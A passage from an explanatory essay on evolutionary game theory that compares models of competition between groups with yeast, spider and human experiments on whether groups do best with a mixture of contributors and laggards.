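| 1.0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0% | 0 |

In these games, the share of contributors in the population ends up as far below the best share as the best share is below 100%. When groups do best with three contributors in five, the population approaches one contributor in five. When groups do best with an even split, contribution disappears at every value of λ.

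Competition between groups also falls short of the best mixture in a second family of games, where a laggard earns more than a contributor only while more than half the group contributes. Without competition between groups, each group would settle at an even split. Strong competition brings the population close to 75% contributors when the best share is 87.5%, but leaves it at 50% when the best share is 75%.

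### Why the average payoff has a ceiling

Cooney and Mori (2022), in *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection*, proved a more general result for any smooth payoffs where laggards always earn more than contributors in the same group, but an all-contributor group earns more than an all-laggard group. In the long run, the population's average payoff cannot exceed that of an all-contributor group. Cooney called this limit the "ghost of lower-level selection" in 2018 and later the "shadow of lower-level selection".

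A simplified version of the argument has four steps:

1. The share of contributors inside a group only ever falls. Every mixed group therefore descends from a group with more contributors and, far enough back, from one with hardly any laggards.
2. In a group with hardly any laggards, their share grows at the rate π(1), which is their lead when nearly everyone contributes. The longer a line of groups has lasted, the closer to full contribution it must have started, and the fewer such groups there were. This loss proceeds at the rate θπ(1), where θ measures how scarce groups close to full contribution were at the start. If every share of contributors was equally common, θ is 1.
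3. For most of their history, these lines of groups copied themselves at the rate of a group of contributors, because they spent most of it close to full contribution. They passed through the best mixture only briefly.
4. In a lasting population, copying has to make up for the loss, so λ(G(1) − Ḡ) = θπ(1). Rearranging gives

Ḡ = G(1) − θπ(1)/λ.

As λ grows, the last term approaches zero and the average payoff approaches G(1) from below. Contribution persists only if λ exceeds θπ(1)/(G(1) − G(0)).

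Groups with the best mixture copy themselves fastest, but they do not keep that mixture. Groups close to full contribution are the only source of new mixed groups, and they would become rarer if the population's average payoff rose above G(1).

For some starting populations, the mix of groups never settles, but its average payoff over a long period cannot exceed the same ceiling. Groups that start with no laggards never acquire any, because the model has no mutation. These groups usually take over, so everybody contributes even if a mixture would be better.

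The ceiling applies to payoffs, not to the number of contributors. In the games between pairs, the population always has too few contributors, but Cooney and Mori show that for some benefit curves it settles with more than the best number.

### The ceiling in the running example

Cooney and Mori do not discuss threshold games, but their theorem can be applied to one. In a very large group, "three out of five" becomes "60% of members". The theorem requires smooth payoffs, so the sharp threshold has to become a steep S-curve, which here rises from 0 to 1 just below 60%. With c = 0.3, the conditions hold:

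- A group's average payoff is its benefit minus 0.3x, which changes smoothly with x. It is 0 for a group of laggards and 0.70 for a group of contributors.
- No single member of a very large group is pivotal, so a laggard earns 0.3 more than a contributor at every value of x.
- If every share of contributors is equally common at the start, θ is 1.

Contribution then survives if λ is above 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and the average payoff is 0.70 − 0.3/λ.

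| Strength of competition between groups (λ) | Average payoff |
| --- | --- |
| 0.43 or less | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.697 |
| Without limit | 0.70 |
| Best group | 0.82 |

As λ grows, the groups gather on the steep part of the curve, where a group gets about 88% of the benefit. Their share of contributors is only slightly below 60%, so the population has nearly the right number of laggards, but its average payoff is the same as if everyone contributed.

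The loss is smaller if members of a large group hunt in random parties of five, because a hunter can then be pivotal. Selection inside the group alone keeps 66% of members contributing. For such cases, Cooney and Mori split the range of x at the equilibria of selection inside groups and treat each part as a separate population. By their method, competition between groups starts to raise contribution when λ is above about 2.6 and brings it towards 80%, while the best share for such a group is 89%. The ceiling on average payoff is again 0.70, but the best possible average payoff is only 0.72.

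### Remedies inside groups

Mechanisms such as reciprocity and assortment, in which contributors interact with one another more often than they would by chance, can reduce the laggards' advantage. Cooney and Mori find that reducing the advantage of holding back among contributors allows weaker competition between groups to sustain contribution, but does not raise the ceiling.

In the running example, if such a mechanism cut the laggards' lead from 0.3 to 0.1 without changing any group's average payoff, contribution would survive at λ = 0.14 instead of 0.43. The average payoff at λ = 1 would rise from 0.40 to 0.60, but it still could not exceed 0.70.

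If the mechanism is strong enough to make contributing the better choice whenever most members contribute, the game inside groups becomes a stag hunt. Any competition between groups then leads to a population in which everyone contributes, provided that some groups start above the tipping point. The average payoff rises to the ceiling but no higher.

A better outcome would require selection inside groups to hold each group at the best mixture, as it could in groups of five whose members adjusted to one another. Cooney suggests looking for mechanisms that remove the conflict between selection within groups and selection between them. Examples are the controls that stop mitochondrial DNA from copying itself without limit inside cells, and those that keep a body's different types of cell in healthy proportions, whose failure can lead to cancer.

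### Comparing the assumptions

Cooney's equation disagrees with Boza and Számadó less than it seems to. Without its first term, which represents competition inside groups, it also leads to exactly the best mixture, because groups that have that mixture keep it. Making λ extremely large has a different effect, because even very weak competition inside a group eventually changes its composition.

The models differ in several other ways:

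| | Cooney's models | Boza and Számadó, lattice | Boza and Számadó, well-mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members in a group | Infinitely many | Five | Five |
| What a new group inherits | The exact share of contributors | The winners' traits, with some mutation | Nothing, because groups form at random at each step |
| How a group can gain contributors | It cannot, if laggards always lead | Mutation | Random sorting |
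| Which groups compete | Any two | Neighbours | Any two |

Averaged over many random contests, Boza and Számadó's rule for contests between groups produces the second term of Cooney's equation, so this rule is probably not the main difference between the two models.

Alexiou and Cooney (2024), in *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection*, studied contests between pairs of groups more generally. Each group's chance of winning depends on the composition of both groups, and a copy of the winner replaces the loser. In their simulations and in a conjectured formula, the average payoff again seems unable to exceed that of a group of contributors.

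Group size probably matters most. In a very large group, the share of contributors can fall gradually from 60% to 59%, and it starts to fall at once. A group of five has exactly three contributors until one of them switches, and it can produce identical copies of itself until then.

A calculation with Boza and Számadó's replacement rules shows how much difference this makes. It assumes no mutation and very many groups of five, which pass on their composition intact and can compete with any other group. Each step includes one comparison between two members of a group and one contest for the whole group.

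1. In a group with three contributors and two laggards, the member chosen to compare itself is a contributor and its rival is a laggard 30% of the time (3/5 × 2/4).
2. The contributor then switches with probability 0.3/1.3, or 23%, because its payoff is 0.3 lower and the largest possible difference in payoffs is 1.3. The group therefore loses its third contributor in 6.9% of steps.
3. Groups of exactly three keep their share of the population if their gain from contests equals this loss. The gain is (0.82 − Ḡ)/0.94, so Ḡ is 0.755.

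The same calculation gives 0.72 for groups with four contributors and 0.70 for groups with five. The type of group with the highest figure takes over, so 93% of groups end up with exactly three contributors and the average payoff settles at 0.755. This average is above the ceiling of 0.70, and it would approach 0.82 if contests were more frequent.

This advantage disappears in larger groups. In the calculation, each group of five faces five contests in the time each member takes to make one comparison. If larger groups also face five contests in that time and need 60% of their members to contribute, groups at the threshold can sustain an average payoff of only 0.70 with ten members and 0.65 with fifteen. With fifteen members, groups made up entirely of contributors do better than groups at the threshold, as in Cooney and Mori's model.

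The frequency of contests matters too. For groups of five, exactly three contributors is the most successful composition only if each group faces at least about 2.7 contests in that time. The simulated groups face about five, but lion prides probably replace one another much less often. This counts against Boza and Számadó's conclusion for lions, although the small size of prides supports it.

The calculation does not fully reproduce the lattice simulation, in which contribution ended up somewhat above the threshold when both kinds of competition operated. The mismatch may be because neighbouring groups are often copies of each other, so many contests change nothing. The unreliability of contributors may also play a part.

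Mutation could move the result in either direction. It can put laggards into groups of contributors, which are the source of all other groups in Cooney's model. But it can also restore a missing contributor to a group of five, creating groups that did not exist before.

In the well-mixed version, groups do not last, so the argument about their ancestors does not apply. With both kinds of competition and a cost of 0.3, the stable share of contributors calculated earlier was 85%. This gives an average payoff of 0.718, slightly above Cooney and Mori's ceiling and very close to 0.722, the highest that random sorting allows.

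### The effect of chance

Cooney derived the equation by letting first the number of groups and then their size, n, go to infinity. Before the second step, the equation includes a term for chance changes in a group's composition, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n and vanishes in infinite groups. In small groups, chance can raise the number of contributors as well as lower it, so a mixed group need not descend from one with more contributors.

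José Fontanari and Maurizio Serva included chance in their models of protocells, simple compartments of self-copying molecules that may have preceded living cells. According to Cooney, they showed that when groups do best with an even mix of two types, the population can settle into groups that contain both. In Cooney's model, where groups are infinitely large, contribution disappears when an even split is best. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of chance, but it suggests that the ceiling is less strict in finite groups.

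### Competition between neighbouring groups

The result could also depend on whether groups compete only with their neighbours. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli, 2026) modelled groups of about 100 individuals arranged in a ring. Each individual had a level of cooperation between 0 and 1, which could mutate slightly. Individuals played a prisoner's dilemma within their group, and each group played another against its two neighbours. Cooperation was therefore at a disadvantage at both levels, and would have disappeared if groups had met at random.

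Groups then split in two at random, with one half staying in place and the other replacing a neighbouring group. Cooperation could survive when a group's success depended on how it compared with its neighbours, but choosing the best or worst group on the whole ring helped much less. Ispolatov and colleagues point out that the best groups usually have cooperative neighbours, so replacing a random neighbour often changes little.

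Boza and Számadó also compare neighbours in their lattice model, which may have helped its contributors. But the ring model has no threshold, and its groups never do best with a mixture of laggards and contributors, so it cannot show whether local competition brings a population closer to the best mixture.

### A simulation that could settle the question

Boza and Számadó's lattice simulation could test these explanations if it included larger groups. The threshold would stay at 60% of members while group size rose from five to ten, twenty and a hundred. Researchers would vary the number of contests per generation independently of group size, and run each combination with and without mutation, and with contests either between neighbours or between any two groups.

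They would also need to record the average payoff as well as the share of contributors, because with a steep threshold both models can produce about 60% contributors. An average payoff well above 0.70 would show that the groups gain from their laggards. If group size explains the disagreement, the average payoff should stay above 0.70 in small groups with frequent contests and fall to 0.70 or below as groups grow.

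## Experiments on mixed groups: yeast, spiders and people

Cooney's models and Boza and Számadó's simulation give different results on whether competition brings groups to the best mixture of laggards and contributors, but in both, a mixture can be best. Researchers can test this by comparing real groups that contain laggards with groups that contain none. They can also watch how members become laggards or contributors.

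Microbes suit the comparison well because a researcher can delete the gene for a shared product, mix the resulting laggards with their parent strain in any proportion, and count the descendants a day or two later.

### Yeast that share their sugar

Yeast grows fastest on glucose. If it has only sucrose, most strains secrete invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose outside the cell. Making the enzyme uses resources, and about 99% of the resulting sugar drifts away to other cells. Producers, the cells that make invertase, are therefore contributors. Non-producers are laggards, although they can also grow slowly on sucrose they take in whole.

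Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden grew the two types together in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast* (2009). *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* reports that most of their cultures converged on a mixture in which both types persisted. This happens mainly because a producer keeps 1% of the sugar, which gives producers a large advantage when they are rare and there is hardly any other glucose. Once producers are common, glucose is plentiful and the 1% does not make up for the burden of making the enzyme.

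Gore and colleagues put this into a simple model. Let x be the share of producers, which also measures how much glucose the culture releases. A producer grows at the rate

(0.01 + 0.99x)^0.15 − c,

and a non-producer at (0.99x)^0.15. The exponent of 0.15 means that growth levels off quickly, since doubling the glucose speeds up growth by only 11%. A lone producer grows at 0.50 − c, while the non-producers around it, in this simplified model, do not grow at all. With a cost of 0.01, the two types grow equally fast when about 10% of the cells are producers.

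At that mixture every cell grows at a rate of about 0.71, whereas a culture of producers alone would grow at 0.99. Gore's yeast therefore supports the balance view. Selection between individual cells maintains the mixture, and in the model the culture gains nothing from its laggards.

### Mixtures that outgrew pure producers

A year later, MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, reported yeast cultures that did better with laggards than without them.

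They first checked that making invertase lowers a cell's fitness but helps yeast grow on sucrose. In a medium where producers made the enzyme but had no sucrose to digest, non-producers were 4% fitter. On plates of sucrose jelly, pure populations of producers doubled 0.56 times an hour and pure populations of non-producers 0.46 times.

For the main experiment, they started cultures with between 0% and 100% producers on plates containing 2% sucrose. They let the cells grow until the sugar ran out, then washed them off and counted them. The final number of cells was highest on plates that had started with a mixture of producers and non-producers.

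To find out why, MacLean and colleagues built a model from known details of yeast chemistry and removed its features one at a time. Three features turned out to be necessary:

- **Wasteful growth on abundant glucose.** A culture of producers releases its glucose in one large, brief burst, and yeast turns abundant glucose into fewer cells per gram. If a fifth of the cells are non-producers, the burst is lower and lasts longer, so the same sugar makes more cells. If there are too few producers, most cells have to take in whole sucrose, which is also inefficient.
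- **Poorly timed production.** Producers adjust their output to the level of glucose rather than sucrose. They go on making invertase after the sucrose has gone, which costs them growth and gains nothing.
- **Spatial structure.** On a plate, cells stay where they land, so producers surrounded by other producers get most of the burst.

Removing any one of these from the model made pure producers the best group again. The researchers tested two of the three predictions in the laboratory. Mixtures had an advantage at 0.1% sucrose but not at 0.01%, where yeast waste hardly any glucose. The advantage also vanished in well-shaken flasks, where all the cells share the sugar equally. The researchers could not easily test the third prediction, about poorly timed production, because that would have required yeast that respond to sucrose itself.

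The poorly timed enzyme resembles the effort of the fourth and fifth hunters in the running example, which gains the group nothing. But a surplus hunter wastes only its own effort, whereas the burst of glucose from surplus producers also makes the other cells use their food less efficiently. MacLean and colleagues remark that production is hard to regard as cooperation when extra producers lower everyone's fitness.

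They also worked out that, in a game between pairs, a population does best with some laggards if a mixed pair earns more in total than a pair of contributors. In the usual snowdrift game, two contributors share the work of clearing a road, so together they earn 2b − c, the same as a mixed pair. A population of contributors then does best, because laggards sometimes meet each other and earn nothing. In the volunteer's dilemma, each contributor bears the full cost. With b = 1 and c = 0.3, a mixed pair earns 1.7 and a pair of contributors 1.4. The average payoff is then highest when 85% of the population contribute, but at 0.72 it is only slightly above the 0.70 earned when everyone contributes.

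The yeast experiment supports the first half of the group-advantage view, since groups with some laggards outperformed groups without any. It does not test the second half, because the cultures never competed or replaced one another, so it cannot show whether competition would bring yeast to the best mixture or, as in Cooney's models, fall short of it.

Competition between cells would not by itself produce the mixture that yields the most cells, because in MacLean and colleagues' model producers and non-producers balance at a different share. From the growth of each type, they estimated that the two would balance at about 38% producers when well mixed on the plate and 46% when less mixed. The model also predicts that a culture at the balance point outgrows one made up only of producers. In the running example, by contrast, the stable mixture averages 0.59, less than the 0.70 from full contribution.

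### A benefit that levels off

Yeast does not play a threshold game in these experiments. In Gore's model, the first producers bring the largest gains and each further one adds less, so the game behaves like the volunteer's dilemma and has no tipping point. In MacLean's cultures, the yield even fell beyond a certain share of producers.

Yeast come closer to playing a threshold game when sugar is scarce. *Sucrose Utilization in Budding Yeast* describes conditions in which single cells cannot grow but clumps can, because cells in a clump catch some of the sugar their neighbours release. Several producers must then be close together before any of them benefits, as in a game with k above 1.

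According to the same work, producers' share rises on sparsely populated plates, where most non-producers are too far away to catch the sugar, and falls on dense ones. Similarly, in Károlyi and Scheuring's model, sparser populations have a higher share of contributors.

### Whether mixed cultures last

A culture that yields more cells now can still do worse later. Gore made a related point in *Cheating yeast help group*, The Scientist's report on MacLean's experiment. He said that if the two types grow at different rates, their ratio will change, so researchers still have to ask what the population will evolve into.

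Gore and Alvaro Sanchez then followed mixed yeast cultures over many generations, transferring samples to fresh medium. The cultures spiralled towards a stable mixture because the share of producers and the size of the population affected each other. When producers were few, the population shrank. Producers had the advantage in a smaller population, so their share rose and the population recovered, and then non-producers spread again. The smallest populations died out even though their share of producers was rising, so the cultures had a tipping point in population size as well as a stable mixture.

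The laggards had little effect on the population's final size. This fits MacLean's flasks, in which mixtures also had no advantage. But Technology Networks' *Cheaters Lessen Colony Survival Under Stress in Yeast Experiment* reports that the mixed populations withstood a sudden shock less well than pure producers. If groups compete by surviving bad years rather than by growing quickly in good ones, laggards could harm a group even where they do not lower its usual yield.

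The best group in a threshold game has a similar weakness, because it has no contributor to spare.

Results from laboratory mixtures may also reveal little about wild yeast. MacLean and colleagues wrote that about 10% of strains do not secrete invertase, and treated this as a natural case of coexistence. Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, examined 110 wild strains of a relative of baker's yeast and found that all of them made the enzyme. Because the two groups described different yeasts, both findings can be right. The only variants were three strains from sugary nectar, which carried extra copies of the gene and made more invertase. Bozdag and Greig think that yeast populations may be adapted to how much sucrose is available locally, in which case the non-producers among domesticated strains need not be exploiting producers.

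Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*, argue that yeast coexistence seemed puzzling because researchers applied the wrong equation. That equation, the replicator dynamics, assumes that every type would reproduce equally fast without the game. But rare producers in sucrose grow faster than rare non-producers because they keep some of the sugar they make.

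Tarnita and Traulsen start instead from the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for interacting species. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of contributors and laggards, the contributors change at the rate

dn₁/dt = n₁(r₁ + a₁₁n₁ + a₁₂n₂),

and the laggards follow a matching equation. Here r₁ is the rate at which contributors grow when rare, and a₁₁ and a₁₂ are the effects of one more contributor and one more laggard on that growth. In their example, a₁₁ = −3 and a₁₂ = −5, while a contributor's effect on a laggard is +1 and a laggard's effect on another laggard is −4. With equal growth rates, laggards drive out contributors, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If contributors grow more than 25% faster when rare, both types survive. If they grow twice as fast, the population settles at 37.5% contributors, although none of the four interactions has changed.

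The argument implies that coexistence in yeast is weak evidence about lions, because a producer cell always keeps a little of what it makes, whereas a lioness who attacks a buffalo alone may get only injuries. It does not affect threshold games in which a lone contributor gains nothing from its effort.

Recent experiments show that this private share can evolve. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* (2024) reports that when producers and non-producers evolved together in sucrose, the producers became fitter. The evolved cells had extra copies of genes for taking up simple sugars, which probably lets them catch more of the glucose they release. Tarnita and Traulsen also cite a 2024 experiment by Lindsay and colleagues, in which yeast evolved to make more of the shared enzyme despite the presence of non-producers. A mixture that is stable when both types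 are fixed may therefore not last, because either type can keep evolving.

### A retracted study of spiders

*Site-specific group selection drives locally adapted group compositions* (Pruitt and Goodnight, 2014), which *Nature* has since retracted, claimed that selection between colonies set the ratio of docile to aggressive females in colonies of the spider *Anelosimus studiosus*. For several years, this seemed to be the most direct evidence for the group-advantage view in wild animals.

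Grinsted, Bilde and Gilbert soon disputed, in *No conclusive evidence of group selection in spiders*, that the field experiment showed group selection. More seriously, McMaster University's *Research Integrity* report on its former professor Jonathan Pruitt concludes that the additional results in the *Nature* paper "never occurred and were simply fabricated". Fourteen months was too short for the experiments and analysis, and the timetable did not fit the spiders' annual life cycle. The university's hearings committee also found some of the paper's stated methods misleading and unreliable.

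The same committee found fabrication and falsification in several other papers, including a 2013 paper on how individual differences shape the division of tasks in a social spider. Retraction Watch's *Spider researcher Jonathan Pruitt faked data in multiple papers, university finds* (2023) reported 15 retractions by then. It also reported that Pruitt typically claimed to have collected data in the field and gave it to collaborators, who trusted it.

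These papers are not evidence for or against any view of laggards. Older reviews and models that cite them as proof of group selection in the wild no longer have that support.

### People who could choose their contributors

Experiments with yeast can show evolution, because the share of producers in a culture changes when some cells leave more descendants than others. In experiments with people, behaviour changes because participants talk, copy one another or learn from earlier rounds, usually within an hour or two. These experiments can show how a group fills its roles, but not whether natural selection produced people who are inclined to lag.

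In the experiment closest to the hunters' problem, van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983, *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*) let members of small groups choose whether to contribute a fixed sum of money. Everyone in a group received a benefit if at least a specified number contributed. Some groups could talk beforehand and others could not.

The groups that talked decided exactly how many contributors they needed and who would contribute. They always obtained the benefit, with almost no wasted contributions. Groups that faced the same problem without talking did worse.

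Naming exactly the required number of contributors makes each one pivotal, so none gains by backing out. If the group in the running example names four members instead of three, any one of them can gain 0.3 by backing out, provided that the others keep their word.

A small chance of failure makes the choice harder. Suppose that each named member turns up 95% of the time:

| Members named | Chance that the group succeeds | Average payoff | A named member's expected gain from turning up |
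| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 86% | 0.69 | +0.60 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.76 | −0.16 |

The group would do better with a reserve, but the reserve removes the self-interested reason for turning up. A group can therefore keep a reserve only if its members are very reliable or have some other reason to keep a promise. The groups that talked had a perfect record, which suggests that their members were very reliable.

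After talking, these groups had only as many contributors as they needed. If talking had helped only by making people friendlier or more willing to give, it would have produced surplus contributors.

This is good evidence that human groups do better when some members hold back by agreement. It does not support random volunteering or selection between groups. The group had excused the laggards, who might have been contributors in another group. People can divide roles in this way without inherited differences between them, as long as they have a way to agree.

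### Groups that had to guess

Croson and Marks (2000), in *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods*, studied how contributions depend on the step return, which is the total value of the good to the group divided by the total contribution needed to obtain it. In the running example, five members each gain 1 and three contributors each pay 0.3, so the step return is 5/0.9, or about 5.6. People contributed more when the step return was higher, both in pooled data from earlier threshold experiments and in a new experiment that compared low, medium and high step returns.

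The balance view predicts the same direction. In the running example, lowering the cost from 0.35 to 0.10 raises the step return from 4.8 to 16.7, and the share of groups that succeed at the stable mixture from 67% to 97%. But people who simply give more to better causes would behave the same way, so the prediction does not distinguish the balance view from that simpler explanation.

Groups in these experiments typically reached the threshold only about 40 to 60 per cent of the time, even though providing the good is in their members' interest once enough others contribute. Rewards alone are not enough for people to work out who should contribute.

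Many threshold experiments also let people give any amount rather than all or nothing. If the total needed is 0.9, five people can each give 0.18. Each then earns 0.82, the same as the average in a group with three contributors and two laggards. Nobody gains by giving less, because the group would lose the good. A group that can divide the total this finely therefore gains nothing from having laggards, and its members can easily guess the rule of equal shares without talking.

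People usually either turn up for a job or don't, as in the volunteer's dilemma. The random mixture predicts that in a larger group each person volunteers less often and the group is more likely to end up without a volunteer. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested both predictions in the laboratory with groups of several sizes.

As the first prediction said, people in larger groups volunteered less often. Contrary to the second, larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer at all. Goeree and colleagues could explain this by adding "noise" to the equilibrium. With noise, people sometimes make the worse choice, but they do so less often the more they stand to gain from the better one.

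The running example shows why a little noise matters so much. Suppose that the odds of volunteering rather than holding back are e^(g/0.1), where g is the expected gain from volunteering. The odds are even when the gain is zero, and about 20 to 1 against volunteering when a person expects to lose the whole cost of 0.3. The group then ends up as follows:

| Group size | Each member volunteers | Nobody volunteers, with noise | Nobody volunteers, without noise | Average payoff, with noise |
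| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 64% | 13% | 9% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 31% | 15% | 22% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 19% | 12% | 26% | 0.82 |
| 50 | 7% | 3% | 29% | 0.95 |

In the exact equilibrium for a group of fifty, each member volunteers only 2% of the time. With noise, each member volunteers at least about 5% of the time, so there is usually at least one volunteer. The average payoff is also higher, because a few people volunteer when they would not if they calculated carefully.

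Experiments on larger groups have found similar results. In an experiment with groups of 3 to about 100 people, volunteering did not rise or fall steadily with group size. In most conditions, participants volunteered more often than the equilibrium predicts, and earned more on average as a result.

These results weaken one conclusion from the volunteer's dilemma, that large groups fail more often, but support its basic idea that people hold back more when others are available to act. They therefore partly support random volunteering, provided the randomness includes behaviour that does not maximise a person's own payoff.

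Goeree and colleagues also found that some people volunteered much more often than others, and could explain this only with a model in which people differ in how readily they volunteer. The participants were therefore more like the village in which some people usually hunt and others usually do not than like a group in which everyone volunteers with the same probability, though the differences were a matter of degree. The experiment cannot show where the differences came from, whether they would last for years, or whether they are inherited.

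In repeated threshold games, people who have just been pivotal seem to expect to be pivotal again, even when the experimenters give them new groupmates. A person can therefore become a regular contributor because their contributions happened to be pivotal for several rounds in a row.

### Unequal costs

A group whose members cannot talk may still settle on a volunteer if they can see how they differ. Diekmann's pairs of students mostly did so when volunteering cost one of them less than the other. Diekmann later worked with the sociologist Wojtek Przepiorka on groups in which the task was to punish someone who had behaved badly. One punisher was enough, so the others could benefit from the better behaviour that followed without paying for it.

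In *Individual heterogeneity and costly punishment* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2013), groups whose members had unequal costs of punishing tacitly left the task to the member who could do it most cheaply, contrary to the equilibrium in which members punish at random. This made punishment more effective and less wasteful than in groups with equal costs.

They then let the same people play the volunteer's dilemma together repeatedly, in *“Take One for the Team!”* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2016). Groups whose members had equal costs tended to take turns volunteering. Groups in which one member had a lower cost tended to leave it to that member.

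Turn-taking and relying on one regular volunteer both avoid the failures of random volunteering, but they distribute the work differently. If one member of a group of five has a cost of 0.1 and always volunteers, that member earns 0.9 and the others earn 1, an average of 0.98. When everyone's cost is 0.3, taking turns gives an average of 0.94. The regular volunteer is therefore slightly worse off than under turn-taking, while everyone else is better off. That may be why a small difference in cost could leave a group undecided between efficiency and fairness.

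These experiments give the clearest support for fixed roles among people who cannot make an agreement. The experimenters assigned the costs, so the volunteers did not need to be generous by nature. The regular volunteer in one group would probably have been a laggard in a group where someone else had a lower cost of volunteering. In lions, by contrast, body size did not explain who led.

### Contests between groups of people

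Contests between groups usually raise contributions in public goods games with people, as in the experiments by Puurtinen and Mappes, so competition can reduce free riding. But these results cannot show that laggards help a group to win, because the group that contributes most in total usually wins.

The effect of the rule is easy to see in the running example. Suppose that two groups of five each have three contributors, that the winner of a contest receives an extra prize of v per member, and that a tie gives each group an even chance. A laggard considers joining the contributors:

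- If the group with more contributors wins, joining turns a tie into a win. The laggard gains v/2 and pays 0.3, so any prize above 0.6 is enough to draw it out.
- If the group with the higher average payoff before the prize wins, joining lowers the group's average from 0.82 to 0.76 and turns a tie into a defeat. The laggard loses v/2 as well as the 0.3, so a larger prize gives it a stronger reason to stay at home.

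Contests in Boza and Számadó's simulation depend on average payoff, so experiments that reward total contributions neither refute nor support their conclusion.

Prizes also work differently from selection between groups. A prize changes what each member stands to gain, and people adjust their behaviour within minutes, so a rise in contributions shows only that people respond to incentives. To imitate selection between groups, an experiment would have to keep the same people together for many rounds and then replace the members of failing groups with newcomers who adopted the roles of a successful group.
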